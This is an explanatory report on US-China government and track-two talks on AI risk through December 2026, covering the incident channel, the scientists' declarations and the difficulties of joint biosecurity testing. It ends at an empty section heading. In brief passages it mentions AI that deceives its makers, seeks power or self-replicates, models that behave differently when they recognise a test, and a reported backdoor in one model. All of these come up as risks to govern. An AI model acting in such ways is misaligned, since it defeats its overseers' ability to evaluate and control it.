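# US-China talks on AI rules and norms, and what China has signalled about taking part

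## Where the talks stand and the terms needed to follow them

The United States and China have tried twice since November 2023 to hold regular government talks on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and the second attempt is still running as of 6 December 2026. The White House calls the current talks the US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue, and Beijing calls them the China-US AI Dialogue. The two governments have agreed to open an incident channel, a line on which either would alert the other to a serious AI incident, but they have not published its working rules. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also described an understanding between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI. The two governments have signed no binding rule on AI with each other.

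US and Chinese officials first met for talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but no second round followed. Chivvis and Hsia (2026) describe Biden's approach to China as a framework for competition "with an eye toward coexistence". When Trump met Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, the two sides agreed to a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*. Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) reports few other major new deals from that summit. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists in US-China technology ties, calls the promise of the new channels "uncertain".

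The aims Bessent described for the dialogue are modest, and none would require a company in either country to build less or more slowly. In a speech in New York on 10 November, he said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (Reuters in The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgment in command.

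Much about how the channel would work is still not public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether officials held the dialogue's next exchange, which the governments had announced for November. Bessent said beforehand that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, described the 19 November meeting in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It reported that Xi called for joint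 work against AI safety risks, but it mentioned no session of the dialogue. The two governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the November exchange.

### Terms

*Official talks*, or track one, are meetings in which people speak for their governments, such as the session on AI that US and Chinese officials held in the United States in September 2026. *Non-official talks*, or track two, bring together scholars, former officials or company staff who speak only for themselves. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a series of these on AI and national security since 2019. Panels about the talks are separate from both tracks. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), for example, was a public online discussion on 23 November that involved no negotiation.

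In *track 1.5* talks, serving officials also attend, but in a private capacity. The political dialogue held in Beijing on 12 November 2026 is a near example. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026), people from Chinese government departments, think tanks and universities met Americans from political parties, business and the strategic community. The label fits only loosely, because Xinhua did not report in what capacity the Chinese officials spoke and the theme was the relationship as a whole. The label matters because an official who concedes a point in track one commits a government, at least politically, while a retired general who uses the same words at a track-two meeting commits nobody.

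A *readout* is a government's own published summary of a meeting. The American readout of the September 2026 Washington summit is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese one is the list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Both governments announced the dialogue, described its purpose as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits", and confirmed the incident channel. The differences are small. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had announced both leaders' agreement to call the technology "super intelligence"; the Chinese list uses "AI" and has no item on a change of name. Stan and Berkowitz both give the American timetable as "by" November, while the Chinese list has "in"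 November.

Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found a wider gap between the two governments after the May summit. Both announced "strategic stability" but meant different things by it, as Washington was presenting deals while Beijing was presenting a doctrine. It is safest to treat a point as agreed only when both governments' readouts contain it, and then to check whether they mean the same thing by it.

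A *norm* is a shared expectation about behaviour that no treaty or court enforces. A *binding rule* is one that a state has accepted as law, such as those in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which both countries have joined. The US-China understanding on military AI is at most a norm. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, Bessent describes a shared view that a person must take part in any decision to start a major military operation. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how this would work. The governments also haven't published a common definition of *human control*, the principle that people, not AI systems, make or can stop the decisions that matter.

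A *confidence-building measure* is a limited step, such as notifying the other side of an event, that aims to prevent misunderstanding without changing either side's capabilities. The incident channel would be one. The two militaries plan another, a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention, which the last item on the Chinese list says they agreed to conclude "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments agreed to speed up that work. It also reports no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

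A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. In May 2026, Bessent gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example and said he expected similar jumps in capability from Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. *Export controls* here means the US rules restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, including for overseas data centres where Chinese firms can rent computing power. So far Washington has pursued the controls and the talks in parallel. Bessent and Chinese officials did not discuss chip controls when he proposed an alert system in September, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

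### What "China joining" can mean

People who ask whether China will "join" international AI rules may mean any of three acts, and each needs its own evidence.

China took part in a two-country channel in Geneva in 2024 and agreed to do so again in 2026. Taking part commits China to little, because the two governments talk in private and either can stop without breaking a promise to anyone else. Evidence that the channel is being used would show real participation, such as a session that officials held, a named person to answer the line, or an alert that one side sent and the other acknowledged.

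China can also sign declarations alongside many other states, as it and the United States did with the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in November 2023. Signing is public, so a government puts some of its reputation at stake, but the texts are general and provide for no inspection. A signature is good evidence of what a government is willing to endorse alongside other states, but other evidence is needed to show that it has changed what its laboratories or army do.

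China can also join a standing body with members, staff, a budget and votes. Much then depends on who wrote the charter, because a founder chooses the agenda and, to a large extent, the other members. In July 2025 China proposed such a body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with a planned headquarters in Shanghai. A year later, at a conference in the same city, China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly from the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). China's enthusiasm for a body it proposed is weak evidence that it would accept one in which other governments could question its companies.

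The American record is the clearest evidence that a government's decision on one of these acts does not reliably predict its decision on another. In February 2025 the Trump administration declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. Nineteen months later the same administration agreed to a two-country channel with China. Agreeing to the channel did not soften its view of standing bodies. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

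China's choices also need to be considered separately. Signing a broad declaration is little evidence that an official in Beijing would answer the phone during an incident, and answering it would not mean accepting outside oversight. These acts may be related, since a government that has talked in private for a year may find a public text easier to sign. But that is a guess about how trust grows, and it needs its own evidence.

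### The offices on each side

| Office | What it controls |
|---|---|
| White House and National Security Council (US) | The president's decisions; council staff reconcile the departments' positions and prepare leaders' meetings |
| State Department (US) | Diplomacy, embassies and the negotiation of formal agreements |
| Treasury (US) | The American side of the trade talks; sanctions; limits on US investment in Chinese AI and chip firms |
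| Commerce Department (US) | Export controls and chip licences; the government's centre for testing advanced models |
| Foreign Ministry (China) | Diplomacy, China's positions at the United Nations, public statements on foreign policy |
| Commerce Ministry (China) | Day-to-day work on the trade talks; China's own export controls, including those on rare earths |
| Cyberspace Administration (China) | Rules for AI services open to the Chinese public, including security reviews before launch |
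| Communist Party's foreign affairs office (China) | Preparation of foreign-policy decisions for the Party commission that Xi chairs |

The first attempt ran mainly through the National Security Council and the State Department on the American side and the Foreign Ministry on the Chinese side. The second began in the *trade channel*, the regular economic and trade consultations that Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng lead. On 24 September 2026, a spokesman for the Chinese Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was also the first for the Trump administration, as Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) put it in July, but the two countries had already held talks on AI in Geneva.

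The offices that lead the talks do not control every issue the talks touch on. When CNBC asked Bessent in May about approvals to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China, he said he had no knowledge of them and that such decisions belonged to Commerce, The Daily Signal reported. In November he played down differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip limits and said that officials were all committed to following Trump's instructions. Bessent has also offered to exchange practices for evaluating models, but the government's testers work at Commerce.

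China has a similar split. If an alert concerned a model on sale to the Chinese public, the Cyberspace Administration would be the natural office to order changes, but the Commerce Ministry's spokesman did not mention that agency in September. The two countries' defence establishments, which the table leaves out, would have to carry out any limit on military AI. A delegation of trade officials can pass on warnings and arrange further meetings, but it would need other offices to take part, or an instruction from the leaders, to settle chip sales or take a model offline.

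### Events, November 2023 to December 2026

The last entry is a plan.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | The United States and China both sign the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain |
| 15 November 2023 | Biden and Xi meet in Woodside, California, and agree to government talks on AI |
| 21 March 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a US-drafted resolution on AI by consensus |
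| 14 May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold the Geneva talks |
| 1 July 2024 | The UN General Assembly adopts a China-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden and Xi, in Lima, affirm human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| 10–11 February 2025 | China signs the closing statement of the Paris AI summit; the United States does not |
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes WAICO in Shanghai |
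| 30 October 2025 | Trump and Xi meet in South Korea |
| 14–15 May 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing and agree to new AI talks |
| 17 July 2026 | China forms AI partnerships with 28 nations at the Shanghai AI conference |
| 21 July 2026 | Reuters reports that the two governments plan AI talks for September |
| 20 September 2026 | Bessent proposes an AI alert system to Chinese officials in New York |
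| 23–25 September 2026 | Xi pays a state visit to the United States |
| 24 September 2026 | China's Commerce Ministry announces that a first AI dialogue has taken place in the trade channel |
| 26 September 2026 | Both governments announce the AI Dialogue and the incident channel |
| 10 November 2026 | Bessent sets out the aims of the dialogue in a New York speech |
| 16 November 2026 | The US Commerce Department tightens export controls on AI chips |
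| 19 November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen |
| 20 November 2026 | Bessent describes the understanding on military AI |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami |

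## Using non-official talks to find subjects both sides will discuss

Officials planning talks on AI first need subjects that the other side will agree to discuss. American and Chinese scholars, former officials and company staff have been looking for such subjects at non-official meetings since 2019, with some success. The best candidate at the end of 2026 is misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals, especially in hacking and biology, because neither government wants it and both can say so without conceding much. There is much less evidence that the meetings changed what either government later did.

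### How the meetings work

Most series of non-official talks have private donors and a host in each country that picks its own delegation. In the Brookings-Tsinghua series, the Chinese host is Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published shortly before the official Geneva talks, two private philanthropies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the series, and the teams met in neutral countries. Because the money is private and the meetings are in third countries, neither government has to defend the expense or receive the other's delegation.

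Hosts favour people who have worked in government or who advise it. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's top policy official under Biden, has led the American team in the Brookings series, and the Chinese participants include Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, and Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar of internet governance. Other contacts are much less formal. In April 2026 three American policy researchers spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing and spoke at two public forums about the risk of people losing control of AI. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026) write in *Ahead of Beijing* that some of their most substantive conversations took place in hallways and over meals, with people who included officials and industry representatives.

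Many meetings of this kind follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. Brookings describes the practice in its own series only as working "with discretion". Because of this privacy, outsiders have to rely on the participants' accounts of what they agreed, unless the participants publish a text.

Chinese participants usually need more permission than Americans do. Most work for public universities or ministry-affiliated institutes, which generally have to approve foreign travel and often joint texts. A Chinese signature therefore suggests that someone higher up did not object, but it does not mean the government supports the text. Asking early which approvals a guest needs can help conveners avoid a late refusal, which can leave a delegation with nobody who knows the subject.

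The results of these talks reach officials mainly through personal contacts. Former officials brief their old departments, and some conveners include a session with serving officials. In Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings series of talks, said the talks appeal to governments because outsiders can explore an idea while governments keep "total deniability". He added that people in office have little time for hundred-hour dialogues or fifty-page studies.

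### Brookings and Tsinghua: what the words mean

The Brookings series grew out of a session on AI at a Tsinghua peace forum in July 2019, where Brookings staff approached Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who chaired CISS. The two teams first met that October. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, recalled the worry behind it in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), the transcript of a webinar with participants. AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human Go players, had helped set off talk of an arms race, while the two countries hardly spoke to each other about AI. Meserole and his colleagues also believed that norms against the spread of nuclear weapons had begun between two rivals and then extended to other countries, and they hoped AI norms would do the same.

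The participants soon found that they lacked shared definitions of basic terms. At their ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they went through the first six entries of a glossary, including "autonomous weapons systems", "lethality" and "human-machine interaction". They compared the definitions that each government's agencies had published to see where they differed, and did not try to write a joint definition. China Daily quoted Dong Ting of CISS as saying the point was "understanding why we define things differently". The teams published the glossary in August 2024. At the twelfth round, again in Munich, in February 2025, they exchanged 20 terms for AI risks and each side wrote its own definition of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

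A glossary is a modest result for years of meetings, but an official who proposes "human oversight" of a weapon can use it to check what the phrase commits the other side to before basing a negotiation on it.

By spring 2024 the teams had also agreed that the use of weapons with AI should comply with the laws of war, especially the duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid disproportionate harm, and that people should oversee such weapons and keep the final decision on nuclear use. Members of both delegations later wrote about limits on military AI, as Sisson did in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. By June 2026 the series had reached 14 rounds, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a CISS collection. In 2025 Xiao thought that the experts had come to understand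 and trust each other, but that the tension between their governments had limited what they could do with it.

### Companies in Geneva, 2023

The Shaikh Group, a private mediation organisation, convened separate talks in Geneva in July and October 2023. The Financial Times, which disclosed the meetings in January 2024, reported that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua and other state-backed Chinese institutions. It named no leading Chinese AI company among the participants, so the talks were mainly between Western companies and Chinese academics. Neither meeting is known to have produced a public statement, and it is hard to say what they achieved beyond introducing the participants to each other.

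### The scientists' statements

Unlike the Brookings series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring scientists together for a few days to sign a text and publish it at once. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, who have both won computing's highest prize, the Turing Award, started the series with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, a former president of the Chinese search company Baidu. The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and, for the London round, on Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

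| Round | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, 31 October 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance; a minimum share of research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Bans on developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
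| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | International agreements and institutions for AI emergencies; safety guarantees from developers; money for safety research and for ways to verify claims |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Compulsory safety evaluations and monitoring; "red lines" that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate; systems designed to be safe from the start |
| London, 2026 | Recognition by states of a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse; coordinated prevention |

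Some of these requests were precise. At Ditchley the scientists asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety, and asked governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024), a collection of such statements, reproduces the passage. At Venice they proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross the Beijing red lines. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, which carries the Venice text, includes a suggestion that countries could one day make market access depend on compliance. No government would accept that condition quickly, and the US and China are especially unlikely to because they already restrict each other's technology.

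The London request is narrower than the Beijing red lines and probably more useful to a negotiator. To act on the red lines, an official has to take seriously the idea of a machine that seeks power, while accepting the London text requires little more than concern about hackers and bioterrorists. The London signatories also forecast that within a year, on current trends, people with minimal technical skill would have some of the cyberattack abilities that only states have now. They expected biological misuse to follow soon after.

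Biology already had its own US-China track-two talks. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association published seven priorities from those talks. Their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026) calls for joint assessment of biological risks, including those from AI, and for compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders and the customers who place them. It also says that nobody should ever create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The DNA screening proposal is specific enough for each government to put into its own law.

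### What the meetings of 2026 added

After Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official talks, the non-official discussion turned to how officials should use them. At an Asia Society event in San Francisco on 9 July, Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued that talking serves American security even if it produces no agreement. Chow reported that she called dialogue "how we get visibility into where China is going" and said that a country that shuts itself out loses the ability to understand China's weaknesses, "much less how to exploit" them. This is a good argument to put to a sceptical Congress, but it would give a Chinese participant who read it a good reason to say less.

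Later that month Alvin Wang Graylin, of the Asia Society's policy institute, went to the World AI Conference in Shanghai and asked people there what they would discuss. His account is in Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. He found that loss of control was largely absent from Chinese laboratories' priorities, and he judged that proposals framed around it were unlikely to make much progress with regulators. He thought joint work against cyber, biological and chemical threats from bad actors had better prospects. Several people also volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear inspections.

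Kelly and colleagues had come home in April more hopeful about loss of control, and concluded that there was a basis for structured dialogue on it. Both accounts can be right, because the April visitors had gone to make the case for that one subject, and people who choose to hear such a case are more likely to care about it. Graylin's contacts included people in the laboratories and others close to the regulators, who would have to carry out any agreement between the governments, so his account is the better guide for an official choosing a single opening topic.

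On 6 October, after both governments had announced the AI Dialogue, three specialists discussed its first steps at Brookings. The fullest account is *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), published by China Daily, which the Chinese state owns. Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and on how to build enclosures that reliably contain a model. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, doubted that arms control was the right template. He said the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need, so he would discuss standards and principles instead.

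Public evidence of direct contact between American and Chinese AI companies is still limited. Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, both signed the IDAIS statement from Venice. Bowman and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of Stepfun, both signed the statement from Shanghai. All three signed as individuals. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, asked the UN Security Council for shared incident reporting or alerts. They were speaking to governments, not to Chinese developers.

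### Two studies of suitable subjects

Conveners can also find subjects by comparing documents from the two countries. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) draws on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American, including laws, standards, company white papers and papers that accompany new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line and extracted 430 passages, each labelled by the risk or governance method it dealt with. Two coauthors then independently graded the overlap between the countries in each category as strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The team did not calculate a formal measure of how often the coders agreed.

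They found strong overlap on the risks from AI systems that perform unreliably or tell users too little about how they work. They also found strong overlap on using AI itself to improve safety and on bringing companies, academics and officials together. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, model evaluations and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). It was weak on privacy, liability and the disclosure of information.

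The categories with strong overlap would make a poor agenda for talks. Each government can make AI products more transparent to its own users without the other's cooperation, so agreeing on this leaves diplomats little to negotiate. Dangerous capabilities had only moderate overlap, but the harm they cause can cross borders.

The sample is also biased. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the federal executive branch, many of them from Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Of the 241 Chinese passages, 115 came from companies. The comparison is therefore, to a fair extent, between a revoked American order and Chinese corporate white papers. The study acknowledges the revocation and argues that American interests have changed less than the language. It is still a useful list of subjects that someone in each country has already written about, but an official should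 check each one against current policy before proposing it.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines what each side would risk by cooperating. Joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to do damage, for example by planting a hidden weakness in shared software. The paper assesses four areas of research against these dangers, using arguments from cases and literature rather than experiments.

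The paper rates verification and protocols as easier areas. Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power went into training a model, so the checker need not discover anything new. The paper compares it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory with certified cameras of a fixed resolution. Protocols are written procedures, and they are easier because the parties mostly set down what they all know. A common definition of an "AI incident" is one example. The paper rates shared infrastructure and shared evaluations as harder because both can give the other side tools that also improve a model.

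*Topics for track IIs*, a 2024 brief by Guest and Williams, names two of the leaks that a convener should worry about. "Proliferation" is the spread of knowledge about how to build more dangerous systems. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is accidentally revealing how capable a country's or a company's systems already are. An engineer who says that a certain test has become too easy, for instance, can reveal what a system can do without revealing how to build it.

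### A worked example: testing for biological misuse before release

The AI Dialogue could discuss tests, run before a model's release, of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Both countries have reason to care about this risk. Xiao wrote before the May summit that small groups might gain abilities once confined to state laboratories, and called for joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing. *Special Edition*, a newsletter issue on the 2025 Shanghai conference, recorded a similar warning about misuse from the head of a state-affiliated Chinese think tank.

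In a thorough test, testers ask the model questions about laboratory work, using prompting tricks to draw out its best answers. They may also run an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps by comparing volunteers who use it with volunteers who have only the internet. Someone then has to decide what result is bad enough to delay the release. The two sides could share any of these parts, but the consequences would depend heavily on which one. The last column below is a judgement based on each group's interests.

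| What one side shares | What the other side could learn | Who would probably object |
|---|---|---|
| The kinds of misuse it tests for | Little that isn't public | Few people |
| The procedure, and the result that would delay a release | How much risk the government tolerates | Companies that fear the threshold will become binding |
| The questions and answers | Which steps in dangerous work are hard; a score to train a model towards | Biodefence and intelligence agencies |
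| The prompting methods | Ways to get more out of its own models | American AI companies and export-control officials |
| Results for a named model | How capable the model is and where its safeguards fail | The model's maker; security agencies |
| Access to an unreleased model | All of the above, with a chance to tamper | Almost everyone |

Prompting methods are riskier to share than they look. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which is valuable in evaluations but also improved performance on many ordinary tasks. Some developers later built it into their products. If an American tester explained such a technique to make a Chinese safety test more accurate, it could also make the Chinese model better at other tasks.

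Mutual access to models would also benefit China more than the United States, and US officials would notice this. Several leading Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so American testers can already download and examine those models without anyone's agreement. Chinese testers can't do the same with the strongest American models, which are closed.

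Companies have trouble arranging joint tests even inside one country. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI "nearly agreed" earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Suspicion is greater between the two countries. According to Tsinghua CISS, Alibaba banned Anthropic's Claude internally after a Chinese vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model, while American officials considered extra security reviews for Chinese models. In a joint test, each side would have to run software that its own security agencies distrust. Chinese laboratories would probably also bring up their access to chips. Graylin heard several people there argue that Washington would allow them more computing power if it cared about safety, because laboratories short of computing power cut corners on testing.

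A less obvious difficulty is that the two sides mean different things by passing a test. Siddiqui and colleagues found that a leading Chinese test, from a think tank under the industry ministry, grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as forbidden content. Biden's order focused on how much a model adds to what a person could already do with the internet. A model that refuses to give a recipe but helps a user correct a failed experiment might pass a test for forbidden text, but it would fail one that measures added ability. If the governments exchanged results before agreeing on what passing means, each could in good faith give the other false reassurance.

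The first two rows of the table are therefore the best place for talks to begin. Each side could explain its procedure and what it counts as failure. Each could then apply one agreed procedure to its own models, using harmless biology in place of dangerous biology, and compare how well the method worked. Neither side would share its questions, prompting methods or results for named models. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure environments in which testers can evaluate a model without revealing the test data, which might later allow closer cooperation. If even this proved too sensitive, the two sides could discuss the screening of DNA orders that NTI and CACDA proposed, which would address the same danger at a later step without involving either side's models.

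### Did the talks shape what governments agreed?

People close to the non-official talks tend to think they help the two governments talk to each other. An article in China-US Focus credits these channels with "laying an important foundation" for direct dialogue between the governments, and the Brookings team wrote in 2024 that it was discreet partly to give officials the confidence to talk. To test such a claim, one would look for an idea from the meetings that reached an official and led to a decision the official would not otherwise have made.

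For IDAIS, the first two steps are on public record. After the Beijing round in March 2024, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic by the organisers' account. In July 2025 the scientists presented the Shanghai statement to senior officials and technology executives. The same week, according to TMTPost, Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, received the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, one of the signatories, with other conference guests. Another signatory was Wei Kai, who directs the AI institute at the industry ministry's think tank, the body behind the Chinese test described above. His participation is a more direct route into Chinese practice than any briefing. But no published standard or official text has been traced to one of these meetings.

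Participants cite the nuclear case most often. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams published their view that people must control the use of nuclear weapons about seven months before Biden and Xi affirmed the same principle in Lima. Kahl later said that the presidents had "endorsed this principle". The timing is consistent with the talks having influenced the presidents, but the US government had already included human control in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so Washington did not need a dialogue to reach that position. Any influence would have been on Beijing, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it.

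The only sign that non-official talks influenced the 2026 agreements is similar wording. The Venice signatories asked for incident reporting in 2024, and Xiao recommended better communication about major AI incidents before the May summit. The two governments announced an incident channel in September 2026, but hotlines are an old idea in diplomacy, and officials could have thought of one on their own. Roytburg pointed out that Bessent's proposal for AI alerts resembled what Amodei asked of the Security Council, but Bessent made his proposal on 20 September and Amodei spoke on the 23rd, so the speech cannot have been the source. She also noted that Xi's phrase about keeping AI "under human control" echoed speakers at the same Council meeting, but Chinese ethical guidelines had used almost the same words in 2021.

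The Biden administration's one official session with China is evidence against the non-official talks having a strong influence on official ones. Ryan Hass, who directs Brookings' China centre and takes part in its dialogue, called the session "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda. The non-official teams had by then been meeting for more than four years, but whatever understanding they had built did not reach the people who prepared the session. It seems fair to credit the talks with keeping a stock of worked-out ideas and a group of people who know each other, but it is unproven that they produced particular agreements.

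### The complaint that the participants already agree

Critics say that these meetings gather people who were already worried about AI and then report that everyone is worried. The IDAIS lists partly support this criticism, since Bengio, Yao and Russell signed all five statements. Outside such circles, people in China seem less concerned. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says warnings of an AI apocalypse feel remote and "distinctly Western" to many Chinese, and suggests that Beijing could respond to a runaway system by shutting it down and arresting those responsible. Graylin's conversations suggest the same. An American official who read only the joint statements would overestimate how much support a proposal on loss of control could get in a Chinese ministry.

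Edelman replied that such talks should be judged by their ideas. They can never claim better access than official talks, he said, but they can hope to contribute better ideas than governments would otherwise have. That is a fair defence of the work on definitions, where participants recorded their disagreements and the result could be useful even if they were not typical of their countries. It does not show that a consensus statement is good evidence of what a country thinks. Chan, himself a think-tank scholar, said that what matters is an official dialogue with a "green light from the top in China".

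Conveners could address much of the complaint by inviting different people. They could include an engineer who runs tests at a Chinese laboratory and sees safety mainly as compliance, someone who has worked for the Cyberspace Administration, and a sceptic such as Lewis. A subject that holds up to a day of objections from those three has a better claim to a place on an official agenda than one the same dozen scientists have endorsed again. If it doesn't hold up, the objections will at least show which office would have blocked it.

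## Getting a first official meeting, 2023 to 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi promised official talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, at what Chinese officials call the San Francisco summit. Their officials met for one day in Geneva six months later, on 14 May 2024, and never held a second round. Most American accounts treat Geneva as a disappointment, but a reader could have predicted much of the trouble by comparing what the two governments published beforehand.

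### What the presidents agreed at Woodside

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister and the Communist Party's senior diplomat, laid the groundwork. They met in Vienna in May 2023 to reopen contact between the governments, then in Malta in September and Washington in October to prepare the summit, according to an official in the White House's *Background Press Call on Administration Travel to China* (2024). Each meeting lasted ten to twelve hours over two days and covered the whole relationship, including Taiwan.

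The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, which says the presidents agreed that their governments should hold talks on the dangers of advanced AI and on making it safer. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the same talks as an example of "dialogue and cooperation" and does not connect AI with risk or safety. Xi described AI as a field of common interest, like climate change. He also complained that American export controls seriously hurt China's legitimate interests.

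When the two governments announced the talks, the United States said they would be about the dangers of AI and China said they would be about cooperation. The term "government talks" fitted both descriptions, so neither side had to correct the other.

The presidents set up a working group on counternarcotics, but for AI they named no group, date or person in charge. The White House ended its readout with a list of continuing working-level consultations, which ranged from arms control to agriculture and disability but did not include AI.

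The Chinese leaders seemed more committed in private than this suggests. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and Wang appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel for AI. Sullivan told the newspaper he believed they "had a conviction" about the need for cooperation but felt much less urgency than the Americans and expected a long process.

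### From Woodside to Geneva

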